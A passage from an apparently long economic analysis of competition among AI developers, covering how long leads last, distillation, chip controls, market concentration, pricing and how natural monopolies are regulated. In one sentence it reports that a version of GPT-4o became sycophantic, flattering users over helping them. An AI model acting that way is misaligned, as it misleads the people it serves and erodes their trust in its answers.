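These figures probably understate the true lead. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. Closed laboratories also keep some of their strongest models to themselves. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, and they put the delay for Claude Fable 5 at about 114 days. A rival that matches the Claude model 93 days after its release is about 207 days behind Anthropic's own researchers. The gap is smaller if the rival also waited before releasing its model.

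### User data

A lead could last longer if customers' use of a product made the product better. Narechania's data loop works this way, but Goldstein and Salib think changes in training have mostly broken it. Laboratories now improve their models largely by reinforcement learning, in which models practice on checkable problems inside virtual environments that engineers build. Progress then depends on the quality of these environments and hardly at all on the number of users. Training on users' preferences can even do harm. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-4o had become sycophantic, flattering users instead of helping them.

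They allow for one exception. A model learning an electrician's job might have to watch a person through a camera and direct the person's work. If much training took this form, user data could matter again, but they note that the company might be paying the person to teach the model.

Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), a commentary on the open-model industry, takes the opposite view, arguing that reinforcement learning has made access to real-world uses more important for improving models. This could happen if a company with many customers learns sooner which tasks its model fails at, and therefore which training environments to build. In that case, customers would help the leader more by revealing these failures than by supplying text.

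According to Korinek and Vipra, the economist Joshua Gans showed in 2024 that learning from data can help a lagging firm more than the leader if the benefit of extra data shrinks quickly enough. He also distinguished training data, which mainly helps a company enter a market, from the data a model receives in use, which affects the cost and quality of existing products.

Whether diminishing returns to data let a rival gain ground depends on how quickly those returns fall. Suppose the leader has data from 9 billion conversations, its rival has 3 billion, and both totals double in a year. If a company with *D* billion conversations has a quality score of 10 × √*D*, the leader goes from 30 to 42.4 and the rival from 17.3 to 24.5, so the leader's margin grows from 12.7 points to 17.9. If quality instead has a ceiling of 100 and the score is 100 × *D*/(*D* + 1), the leader goes from 90 to 94.7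 and the rival from 75 to 85.7, so the margin shrinks from 15 points to 9.

### Switching costs and strategic openness

Customers may stay with a leader after it has lost its technical edge. Korinek and Vipra think this inertia makes it much harder for a rival to win users. Flat monthly fees also discourage switching, because a person who already pays for one chatbot has little reason to pay for another. The two suggest services that offer several models for one fee, and common technical standards that make it easier for businesses to change suppliers.

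For businesses, the main obstacle to switching models is know-how that fits only one model, such as where it makes mistakes and how to word its instructions. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* analyzes how this know-how affects a developer's decision about openness, meaning how much information, tooling and permission it gives people who adapt its model. Publishing weights is at the open end of the scale, and providing good documentation for a paid service is nearer the closed end.

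The analysis covers two periods. In the first, an established developer sets its license fee and decides how open to make its model, and a deployer, such as a company that makes a coding assistant, adapts the model for its users. In the second, an entrant offers a competing model and the deployer chooses between the two. Openness makes the established model cheaper to adapt, but it also makes switching easier, because the deployer can reuse published tools and test procedures with the entrant's model. The deployer's experience with the established model makes it cheaper to keep using that model.

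Suppose the license fees are equal, and adapting the entrant's model costs $10 million if the established developer has published nothing and $6 million if it has published everything. Staying with the established developer costs $9 million minus what the deployer saves through experience. If experience saves $1 million, staying costs $8 million, and the developer keeps its customer only if it publishes no more than half of its materials. If experience saves $2 million, it can publish up to three-quarters.

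The most profitable strategy depends on how much the deployer learns from experience:

- With little learning, the developer publishes everything, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave. The paper calls this Harvest.
- With more learning, it still charges a high fee but publishes less, so that the customer stays. This is Defend.
- With strong learning, it charges a low fee so that the deployer uses the model heavily and gains experience. It can then publish more and still keep the customer, though it stops short of publishing everything. This is Dominate.

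A law requiring full openness could therefore backfire. A developer that can no longer keep its customer has no reason to charge a low fee, so it raises the fee, and the deployer invests less in the product. The paper calls this an openness trap. The trap can disappear when experience carries over from one model to another. A subsidy for using AI can also leave the deployer worse off, if the developer raises its fee by more than the subsidy and publishes less.

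The analysis holds the quality of the established model fixed, so it is of little use for understanding a race in which the entrant's model may be better. Meta's history suggests that a developer's place in the race also affects whether it publishes its weights. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta came late to language models and that giving away the first Llama in 2023 was its only way to matter in the market. Meta kept its 2026 model, Muse Spark, private. It scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 156.1 of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140.8, two days before it released GPT-5, which scored 150.0. Both companies published weights when the model was well behind the best available.

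If this pattern is general, the supply of good open weights depends on there always being a capable developer that is behind its rivals and still has money. Interconnects expects Chinese open-weight laboratories to run into funding trouble as early as late 2026, and their models to show the effects three to nine months later. A possible early sign, recorded by Mozilla, came on August 16, 2026, when DeepSeek raised its price for output between 2.3-fold and 4.6-fold, the first increase in the list price of an open model.

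### Chips, distillation and American policy

Developers also compete for computing, and some get it on better terms. Google trains its models on chips it designs itself. Korinek and Vipra report that in 2024 a bank's analysts estimated Nvidia's share of the data-center GPU market at 98%, and that Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier. In its October 2024 funding round, OpenAI asked its investors, including Nvidia, not to invest in its rivals. Better access to chips also attracts researchers, who want to work where they can run large experiments.

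Goldstein and Salib answer with the example of Google. In 2017, Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it had plenty of money and computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it anyway. The example shows that investors will fund a promising challenger, but a competitive training run cost far less then than it does now.

Governments can also change how long a lead lasts. A developer can keep its weights secret and still lose its exclusivity if rivals distill its model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using model output to build competing models. These terms are hard to enforce because a company distilling a model can look like any other heavy customer. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models,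 as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

The more distillation has helped Chinese developers catch up, the more a crackdown on it would lengthen the American lead. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Kimi K2.5's training cost is low compared with the estimate for GPT-5, which could be due to heavy distillation, good engineering or an inflated GPT-5 estimate.

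A second measure restricts access to chips. Chinese laboratories had been avoiding import restrictions by using Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. Under a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, a data center that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies needs a license for advanced AI chips, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule makes it harder for followers to get the chips to train and run their own models, though weights remain as easy to copy.

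Unnamed sources told The Business Times (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026) that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Suppose Moonshot is two months behind at each release and falls another month behind every month until the next one. Its average lag would then be five months if it released every six months, and eight months if it released once a year. The true effect would probably be larger, since a laboratory with fewer chips would also be further behind at release.

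### AI that speeds up its owner's research

A lead might also last because a laboratory uses its best model to build the next one. Korinek and Vipra write that in the extreme form of this loop, a model would improve itself without human help.

For the loop to keep widening the leader's advantage, they add, the difficulty of further progress must not rise too fast. Jones's growth equation makes the condition precise. Let *A* measure how capable a laboratory's models are. Suppose better models multiply the speed of research by *A*^*a*, while the growing difficulty of new discoveries divides it by *A*^*b*. With a constant *k*, progress is

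d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^(*a* − *b*).

If *a* is greater than *b*, progress accelerates. If it is smaller, progress slows down even though AI is helping.

In this version of the equation too, the lag in months stays fixed and only the difference in ability can change. Suppose *k* = 1 and *a* − *b* = 0.5, which gives *A* = (*t*/2)² after *t* months, and the follower starts six months late. After a year, the leader is at 36 and the follower at 9. After two years, the leader is at 144 and the follower at 81. The gap has grown from 27 to 63, but the leader has gone from four times as capable as the follower to less than twice as capable. If *a* − *b* is 1, the ratio stays constant. The gap and the ratio both grow only if *a* − *b* is above 1.

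Korinek and Vipra's condition is therefore enough for the absolute gap to widen, but a runaway lead needs a stronger one. A runaway lead could also arise if the two laboratories followed different equations, for example because the leader had more chips. A follower might move faster than its own models would allow if it could buy access to the leader's. For this reason, Korinek and Vipra suggest giving outsiders quick access to the leading companies' best tools. A leader could keep its best model for internal research, but it would lose the revenue from selling it.

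There is some evidence that AI already speeds up work inside laboratories. In late 2024, Google announced that AI was generating more than a quarter of its new code. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the share of working days on which contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, added code that would have taken very high effort rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later.

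A fourfold increase in such days does not mean research goes four times as fast. If writing code takes 30% of a project's time and AI makes that part ten times faster, the whole project speeds up by only 37%. Researchers still have to decide what to try and wait for experiments to run, and experiments use most of a laboratory's research computing. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the most important findings.

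If the loop were already strong, closed models should be pulling away from open ones. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose by a month between its two studies, which is weak evidence that they are. But Mozilla estimates that the length of software task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, which suggests that the gap is narrowing. Neither comparison covers the models that laboratories use only internally, where the loop's effects would appear first.

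### What buyers lose by waiting

A lead lets its owner charge more only if customers care about it. Mozilla uses data from METR, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours half the time, while an open model four months behind could manage about seven hours. Mozilla concludes that either model will do for shorter tasks and neither will for much longer ones. The premium comes from the tasks in between, a range that shifts as models improve.

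For many tasks, the choice comes down to what a failure costs. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Suppose one attempt costs $1 with Opus and 10 cents with Ergo. Opus is the better buy when its extra 90 cents is less than the failures it prevents, or

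0.20 × (cost of a failure) > $0.90.

Opus is worth its higher price when a failure costs more than $4.50. A programmer with automatic tests that catch bad code can run Ergo several times for much less than the price of one Opus attempt. A company that would discover the error only after its payment system stopped working is better off buying Opus.

Mozilla's comparison of Kimi K3 with closed models is consistent with this pattern. K3 led the rankings for building websites, where a customer can see at once whether the result looks right. Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 rating points on professional work graded by experts. Under the usual formula for such ratings, graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. Closed models also did better on very long documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of the facts hidden in a text of a million tokens, while DeepSeek V4-Pro found 41%. Developers ran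 most of these tests themselves, so the exact margins are somewhat uncertain.

Some buyers also need a model at least as good as their opponent's. A bank cannot rely on an older model to defend its network if hackers have a newer one. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A law firm or a trading company may have the same need to match its competitors. For these customers the frontier model never becomes a commodity, because there is always a newer one that a competitor might be using.

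Customers pay partly for things that have little to do with test scores. Mozilla's survey of developers found that open models reached everyday use 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and Mozilla attributes the gap to missing tools rather than weak models. Closed services also come with security certifications that a company running its own open model has to arrange itself. Interconnects finds closed models more robust than open models with similar scores, and expects them to dominate among users who keep bringing new problems, such as office workers. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, but they still use Fable for daily work.

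## How concentrated the market is

In theory, one developer or several could survive, depending on what models cost and how similar they are. So far, a few large sellers have repeatedly changed rank. The largest looks more or less dominant depending on the measure used.

### Shares and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index

A simple measure of concentration is the combined market share of the four largest firms. It ignores differences among the four, so competition authorities usually prefer the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. If one firm has 70% and three others have 10% each, the four-firm share is still 100%, but the HHI is 5,200.

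The result depends on which companies count as one firm. Korinek and Vipra report that at the end of 2023, OpenAI took 39% of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30% and Google DeepMind 7%. As separate firms, they contribute 39² + 30² + 7² = 2,470 points. But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, and counting the two as one firm raises the figure to 69² + 7² = 4,810. The first figure is better for studying who sells to customers, and the second for studying who makes the models.

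Measured concentration also depends on how the market is defined. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one account. In 2025 its HHI was close to 8,000 for translation and between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing. The HHI for all uses together was much lower, because different AI developers led in different kinds of work.

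Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that the HHI of the market for running models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, while OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%. Du calls the 2026 market moderately concentrated because its HHI is below 2,500, the threshold for high concentration that US authorities used until 2023. They then lowered the threshold to 1,800, and by that standard the market is still highly concentrated.

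### Money, tokens, downloads and visits

Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, examines four ways of measuring shares and concludes that no available data cover the whole market in comparable units. Each measure has its own blind spot:

- Revenue leaves out a company that downloads open weights and runs them on its own machines.
- Token counts treat a token from a cheap translation model the same as one from the best coding model.
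- Downloads exist only for open weights, and a single download might serve a million people or nobody.
- Web traffic shows visits to chatbot sites but not requests that one company's software sends to another's.

Nobody can add these up, because there is no rate at which a download converts into a dollar.

Measuring market share by spending instead of tokens can reverse the conclusion, even for the same customers. Vercel, which hosts websites, runs a gateway through which businesses send requests to many developers' models. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that Anthropic received 65.1% of the money spent through the gateway in July 2026. That share alone makes the HHI more than 4,200. By tokens, Anthropic had 29.8%, DeepSeek about 25%, OpenAI 12.8% and Google 10.7%, and the HHI was between about 1,800 and 2,000.

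Estimates of how much people use open weights vary even more. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites Mozilla's figures of 20% of tokens and 4% of revenue. On Vercel's gateway, open-weight models had 36% of tokens in July. Their share reached 62% on August 22, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*, which warns against treating one gateway as the market. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (2026) puts their share on OpenRouter at 69.1% for one week in mid-2026, calculated from the models that the site lists by name. Demirer and colleagues note that OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately startups and app developers, who may care more about price than a large bank does.

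Competition authorities normally define a market, then calculate shares, then judge market power. Where reliable shares do not exist, Thomas thinks these steps merge into one inquiry into how competition works, which will need more customer surveys. Aoki (2026), in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, suggests a dashboard that tracks market power, entry, innovation, turnover among leaders, switching and access to key inputs, with the weight given to each measure changing over time.

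### Market shares since 2023

OpenAI's 69% in 2023 was a share of a small market, worth about $3 billion. As other laboratories caught up with GPT-4, customers moved more slowly than the rankings did. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) gives the developers' shares of what businesses spent on language models:

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |
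| Three companies combined | 69% | 88% |
| Sum of their squared shares | 2,693 | 2,770 |

The leader lost its position, but the three companies' combined market share grew and their contribution to the HHI hardly changed. Concentration can stay steady while one leader replaces another, as the theory of natural oligopoly would predict.

*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a report by the venture capital firm a16z, instead found OpenAI still in the lead, with about 56% of spending among the companies whose technology chiefs the firm surveyed. The two surveys probably reached different kinds of company, since a16z's figures seem to leave out startups that sell AI coding tools, and including them would have raised Anthropic's share. The title of The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* gives a still higher figure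 for the two companies together, but it covers only startups, so it excludes Google and Microsoft.

ChatGPT's share of the consumer market fell below 50% for the first time, according to a June report by Hale (2026), *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*. It still had more than a billion monthly users, but Google's Gemini was becoming more popular. Web-traffic figures from the analytics firm Similarweb show the whole market growing as it splits up (Constantin, 2026, *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*).

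Downloads show the largest change. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) traces 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Google, Meta and OpenAI lost their dominance to independent developers and, in 2025, to Chinese companies. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen may be starting a new period of concentration. Lambert and Brand (2026) used downloads and several other measures in *The ATOM Report* and found that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead.

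Market leadership changes fastest where users can most easily switch models. Demirer and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each held the top test score for about a year, while later leaders held it for much shorter periods. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's tokens at some point in 2025. The ten most used models that December had about 60% of use, and none of them had existed in February. On Vercel's gateway, Google's share of tokens fell from nearly 40% in April 2026 to 11% in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1% to a quarter.

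### Prices and margins

Translation was the most concentrated use on OpenRouter, but its customers paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens, compared with $1.40 for search-engine marketing. They mostly chose cheap models, and if a leading translation model had raised its price, they would have had many close substitutes.

The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen very quickly. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. Du estimates that input prices halve every 1.1 years for models below $0.50 per million tokens and every 1.55 years for models between $0.50 and $5. For models above $5, time explains only 3% of the variation in price, so there is no steady decline.

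Developers of closed models seldom cut the price of a model they are already selling. On OpenRouter, closed models changed price in 0.9% of weeks, weighted by use, compared with 10.5% for open models. New versions often launched at the same price as the old ones, as Claude 4 Sonnet did after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Customers therefore get better models for the same money, and the average price paid per token stayed roughly level through 2025.

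The top of the price range has barely moved. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, lists the prices of leading models in January 2025, when OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1-preview. In July 2026, Anthropic charged $50 for Claude Fable 5. Taboga also reports what each model of that month cost to run through the same set of tests:

| Model, July 2026 | Output price per million tokens | Cost of running the tests |
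|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| Grok 4.5 | $6.00 | $640 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $712 |

Kimi K3's output tokens cost 30% as much as Fable 5's, but completing the tests with K3 cost 43% as much, partly because it is verbose. Comparing token prices alone exaggerates the cost gap between a cheap model and an expensive one.

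Du thinks the high price of reasoning models comes from market power, not cost. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens for R1 when OpenAI charged $15 for o1, and Du argues that no company could profitably sell at $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive. This assumes that DeepSeek made a profit and that the two models cost about the same to run, and neither is certain. Later prices are more informative. Competition from R1 briefly wiped out the premium for reasoning, but newer models restored it, and in the next quarter the reasoning price in Du's data was back at $10, more than twenty times the price of ordinary models.

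Economists often measure market power with the Lerner index, (*p* − *c*)/*p*, the share of the price left after marginal cost. In Anthropic's accounts for July to September 2026, total compute and infrastructure costs were 58 cents per dollar of revenue. If inference were the only cost that grew with use, the company's Lerner index would be at least 0.42, well above the thin margins that observers saw in 2024. That margin was not yet enough to cover all of Anthropic's costs.

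Vercel's data suggest that Anthropic has kept a price premium despite cheaper rivals. Its tokens cost 4.4 times the average of all other developers' in July, up from 3.4 times in June, and it received more than 60% of spending in every month measured. The average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell by 13.6% in July because customers moved to cheaper models. With June's mix of models, it would have stayed almost flat. Vercel values requests at list prices, which exclude private discounts, so the true premium could be smaller.

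### Customers who use several providers

A company that already buys from two developers can easily move work between them, which limits what either can charge. In a16z's survey, 78% of companies used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's, so at least 22% used both. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* reports that its busiest customers send requests to more than 30 different models.

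Demirer and colleagues also studied data from Microsoft's Azure cloud, where the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most of those firms still sent over 90% of their requests to one model. Nearly all the popular models on Azure then came from OpenAI, so many firms that used several models relied on only one developer.

Businesses tend to add a second model developer and keep the first. Only 11% of the teams in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* changed providers in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already had. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as many tokens as use of the new model rose, and use of rival models changed little. This suggests Anthropic's customers did not regard other developers' models as close substitutes.

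Gateway customers switch models more freely. Vercel, whose gateway lets customers switch with one line of code, found that three-quarters of its larger teams moved at least a tenth of their tokens to different models in July. It concludes that customers pay Anthropic's higher prices because cheaper models cannot do the same work, not because they are stuck. That is plausible for these customers, but they chose a product designed for switching, so their behavior is weak evidence about a bank that has spent a year building its systems around one model.

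US export controls took Fable 5 off the gateway for three weeks, until July 1. Its daily volume then returned to almost the same level as before, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new to it. Most of the demand after the break came from customers with no earlier habit of using the model.

Demirer and colleagues found large differences in price and speed among hosts that run the same open-weight models. A host that charged 1% less than another attracted only about 1.1% more use, a surprisingly weak response given that both offered the same model. The estimate relies on day-to-day price changes, so it may understate the response if customers take longer to react.

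Lock-in could grow even as tokens get cheaper. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that profits will move from the model to the things around it, such as stored memory and connections to other software. MCP, a shared standard, makes switching easier by letting different models use the same tools. But an agent that has kept two years of notes about a company on its provider's servers is much harder to move to another provider.

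### Chips, clouds and assistants

The layers around the models are more concentrated than the market for models, but non-rival weights are not the main reason. Nvidia has supplied nearly all data-center GPUs, and Korinek and Vipra report near-monopolies at other steps in making chips, from design to manufacturing equipment. Chip designs are non-rival too, so a designer spreads its research costs over every chip it sells, much as an AI developer does with training costs. But programmers have also written a great deal of software for Nvidia's chips using its own system, CUDA, so rivals must match both the chip and the software.

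Nvidia is buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, about 86 times the site's annual revenue. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, reports that the US Department of Justice is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia control how developers get models or tie them to its chips. Nvidia has pledged to keep the site open to other companies' hardware. The purchase would not add to concentration among model developers, but it could affect how easily customers use open models on rival chips.

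In cloud computing, contracts and data centers matter more than weights. Demirer and colleagues found that most closed models were available from only one provider, usually the developer. Any company that can buy or rent enough chips can host an open model, and the number of companies hosting models on OpenRouter grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. After releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscribers because it did not have enough chips to serve them all, as Taboga notes.

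Assistants that act for people, by shopping or booking trips, could become another gateway. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) counts 29 Google products that support Google's assistant, including Android, Gmail and Maps, and 18 Microsoft products that support Microsoft's. A newcomer could match Google's model without any of these products. Colville fears that a few such companies could charge merchants high commissions or steer people toward paying partners. ChatGPT is the main counterexample, since it gained a billion users without an operating system of its own.

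Investors seem to think these surrounding businesses protect a company when a new model arrives. Taboga compared share price moves after two Chinese model releases. Nvidia fell 17% when DeepSeek R1 appeared to show that AI needed fewer chips. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, Nvidia fell only 4.6%, while the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax fell 35.1% and 17.1%. Alibaba and Tencent, which also make models but have large businesses elsewhere, fell about 1%. Company earnings, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran also moved prices that week, so Taboga does not treat the differences as proof of cause.

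### After a bust

Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that an AI collapse like those in the railroad industry could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the panic of 1893, railroads with roughly a quarter of American track went bankrupt, and bankers led by J. P. Morgan merged many of them into a few large systems.

The entry formula shows how this could happen in AI. With a market size *V* of $100 billion and a fixed cost of $4 billion, there was room for four firms. If demand halves, there is room for only two. The two survivors could buy the others cheaply, and when demand recovered, newcomers would have to spend billions to enter against established rivals. Taking over an AI firm would be easier than taking over a railroad, because the buyer can run the failed rival's weights on chips it already has. The buyer could also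 withdraw the rival's model from sale.

A bust would help newcomers in some ways. Chips would become cheaper, skilled researchers would be looking for work, and anyone could still use open weights from a bankrupt developer. These advantages would matter only if investors were willing to fund another developer so soon after losing money on the last ones.

The kind of market that a bust would hit is itself uncertain. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, sorts the possible outcomes by how much capital a competitive model needs and how interchangeable models become:

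| | Models are interchangeable | Models stay different |
|---|---|---|
| **Little capital needed** | Generic AI: many developers sell similar models, like makers of drugs whose patents have expired | Specialized Frontiers: different companies lead in fields where they have special data |
| **Much capital needed** | Brent Crude AI: a few very large companies sell nearly identical tokens, like oil | Big AI: the largest companies keep models that others cannot match |

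Gahntz thinks only Big AI would justify the current valuations of the frontier laboratories. Chip and computing suppliers do well in all four cases, so a government that tracked only the number of model developers could miss the most persistent concentration. Different parts of the market can fit different cases. On Vercel's gateway in July 2026, DeepSeek's cheapest model handled nearly a fifth of all tokens, which resembles Generic AI. In coding agents, Anthropic took more than 80% of the money, which looks much more like Big AI.

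## Ways of regulating a natural monopoly

If one firm can supply a market more cheaply than several could, splitting it up raises costs. Governments have therefore usually left railways, telephone companies and electricity suppliers intact, and controlled what they charge, whom they serve or which other businesses they may own. Regulators developed these methods for services that change slowly, but AI developers replace their products every few months.

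### The pricing problem

Suppose a single AI developer has spent $16 billion on research and training, and has the same marginal cost and customers as in the earlier example of firms entering a market.

| Price per million tokens | Tokens sold | Developer's profit | Buyers' gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 (marginal cost) | 10 × 10^15 | −$16 billion | $50 billion | $34 billion |
| $4 (average cost) | 8 × 10^15 | $0 | $32 billion | $32 billion |
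| $7 (monopolist's choice) | 5 × 10^15 | $9 billion | $12.5 billion | $21.5 billion |

At $2, everyone who values the tokens above their running cost buys them, but the developer never recovers its $16 billion. At $4 it breaks even but loses the customers who would have paid between $2 and $4, which wastes $2 billion of possible benefit. Most of the gain from regulation in this example comes from moving the price from $7 to $4. Cutting it further to $2 adds much less, though that step matters more when the fixed cost is larger.

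Harold Hotelling's *The General Welfare in Relation to Problems of Taxation and of Railway and Utility Rates* (1938) proposes that firms charge marginal cost and governments pay the fixed cost out of taxes. But taxes discourage some work and saving. If each dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 25 cents, a $16 billion subsidy causes $4 billion of harm for a gain of $2 billion. Hotelling favored taxes on land, inheritances and incomes, which he thought did little harm of this kind.

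Ronald Coase argued in *The Marginal Cost Controversy* (1946) that a subsidy makes people who never use the service pay for it, and doesn't reveal whether customers value the service at its full cost. He preferred a two-part tariff, a fixed fee plus a price per unit equal to marginal cost. With 100 million identical customers who each gain $500 before paying the fee, the developer could charge each a $160 fee and $2 per million tokens without losing any of them. When customers differ, the fee can drive some away. A student who would gain only $50 refuses the fee, even though serving the student at $2 would leave the student better off and the developer no worse off. Chatbot subscriptions charge a fee but usually no price per token, so they also encourage people to use tokens that are worth less to them than the tokens cost to produce.

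Ramsey prices, named after Frank Ramsey's 1927 work on taxation, spread the fixed cost across several groups of customers. Let ε be a group's price elasticity, the percentage by which its purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. Each group then pays a price *p* such that

(*p* − *c*) / *p* = *k* / ε,

where *k* is the same for everyone and just large enough to cover the fixed cost. If *k* is 0.5, banks with an elasticity of 1 pay $4 per million tokens, and students with an elasticity of 5 pay $2.22. Students get the lower price because they would cut back the most. The method charges the most to customers with the fewest alternatives, which is hard to defend in public. It also conflicts with a common duty of utilities. As Korinek and Vipra note, American utility law requires that similar customers pay the same price for similar service.

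### Regulating the profit, the price or the franchise

For most of the 20th century, American regulators controlled utilities' profits through rate-of-return regulation. The regulator adds up the firm's operating costs and a fair return on its capital, and sets prices that bring in that total. *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson, 1962) showed that this gives the firm a reason to buy more capital than it needs to produce its output at the lowest cost. If capital costs the firm 8% a year and the regulator allows 10%, every extra $10 billion of equipment adds $200 million to its yearly profit. Later tests on electric utilities gave mixed results, partly because regulators can refuse to count wasteful equipment.

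An AI developer under this system would profit from the data centers it owns, so needing fewer of them would reduce its profit. If its researchers found a way to answer requests with half the chips, the regulator would eventually shrink the capital on which the developer earns a return. Since better methods are a main reason AI gets cheaper, this distortion could do more harm in AI than in electricity. The regulator would also have to decide how many months of sales should pay for a training run. A rate case often takes most of a year, longer than many models stay at the frontier.

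Price caps avoid the first problem. When Britain privatized its telephone company in 1984, the regulator let its average price rise by no more than inflation minus 3 percentage points, and the company kept any savings beyond that until the next review. A cap gives a firm a strong reason to cut costs, but the firm can do so by cutting quality. The regulator also has to guess how fast costs should fall. If the cost of a fixed level of AI ability falls by a factor of five to ten a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a cap that falls by 3% a year would do almost nothing to keep prices near costs.

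With a stricter price cap, the regulator would have to decide what the cap applies to. If it applied to each model separately, the developer could retire the model and launch a successor at a new price. If it applied to the price per token, the developer could earn 30% more per task by making answers 30% longer, or run a smaller model under the old name. A cap on the price of a finished task would work better, but someone would have to define the task and check the result. Developers already tune models to public tests, so the regulator would need private tests and would have to keep replacing them.

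Harold Demsetz asked in *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968) whether governments needed to set prices at all. Even if one firm is the cheapest supplier, many firms can bid to be that firm. If the government gives the franchise to whoever offers customers the lowest price, bidding should push the price down to average cost, or $4 in the example, without the government learning the firm's costs.

Oliver Williamson replied in 1976 with the case of cable television in Oakland, California. The city chose a low bidder, which ran into delays and higher costs and then got the city to relax the terms. Replacing the company would have meant more delay, so the city had little leverage. Longer contracts are more likely to run into events they do not cover.

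Franchise bidding has one advantage in AI, which is that a new winner could simply copy the old winner's weights, while a new cable company has to buy or duplicate wires in the ground. But the old winner's staff and their unwritten know-how would not come with the weights. Writing the contract would be harder still. A call for bids in early 2024 would probably have asked for a better chatbot, but reasoning models appeared that September. A two-year contract would have either left customers with the wrong product or let the winner renegotiate without competition.

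### What the regulator does not know

Rate-of-return regulation gives a firm little reason to cut costs, while a fixed price may leave it with a very large profit. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Incentives in Procurement and Regulation* (1993) traces this tradeoff to the regulator's limited information. The firm knows how low its costs could be and how hard it is trying to lower them, but the regulator sees only its actual costs.

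Suppose training costs an efficient developer $5 billion and an inefficient one $7 billion, and the regulator cannot tell which it faces. Either developer could save $1 billion through extra effort, which its managers would undertake only for $200 million. The regulator has three options:

- A fixed payment that is enough for either developer has to be $6.2 billion. The efficient one then keeps $2 billion.
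- If the regulator reimburses the whole bill, neither developer makes the effort. The regulator pays $5 billion or $7 billion, which averages $6 billion if both kinds are equally likely.
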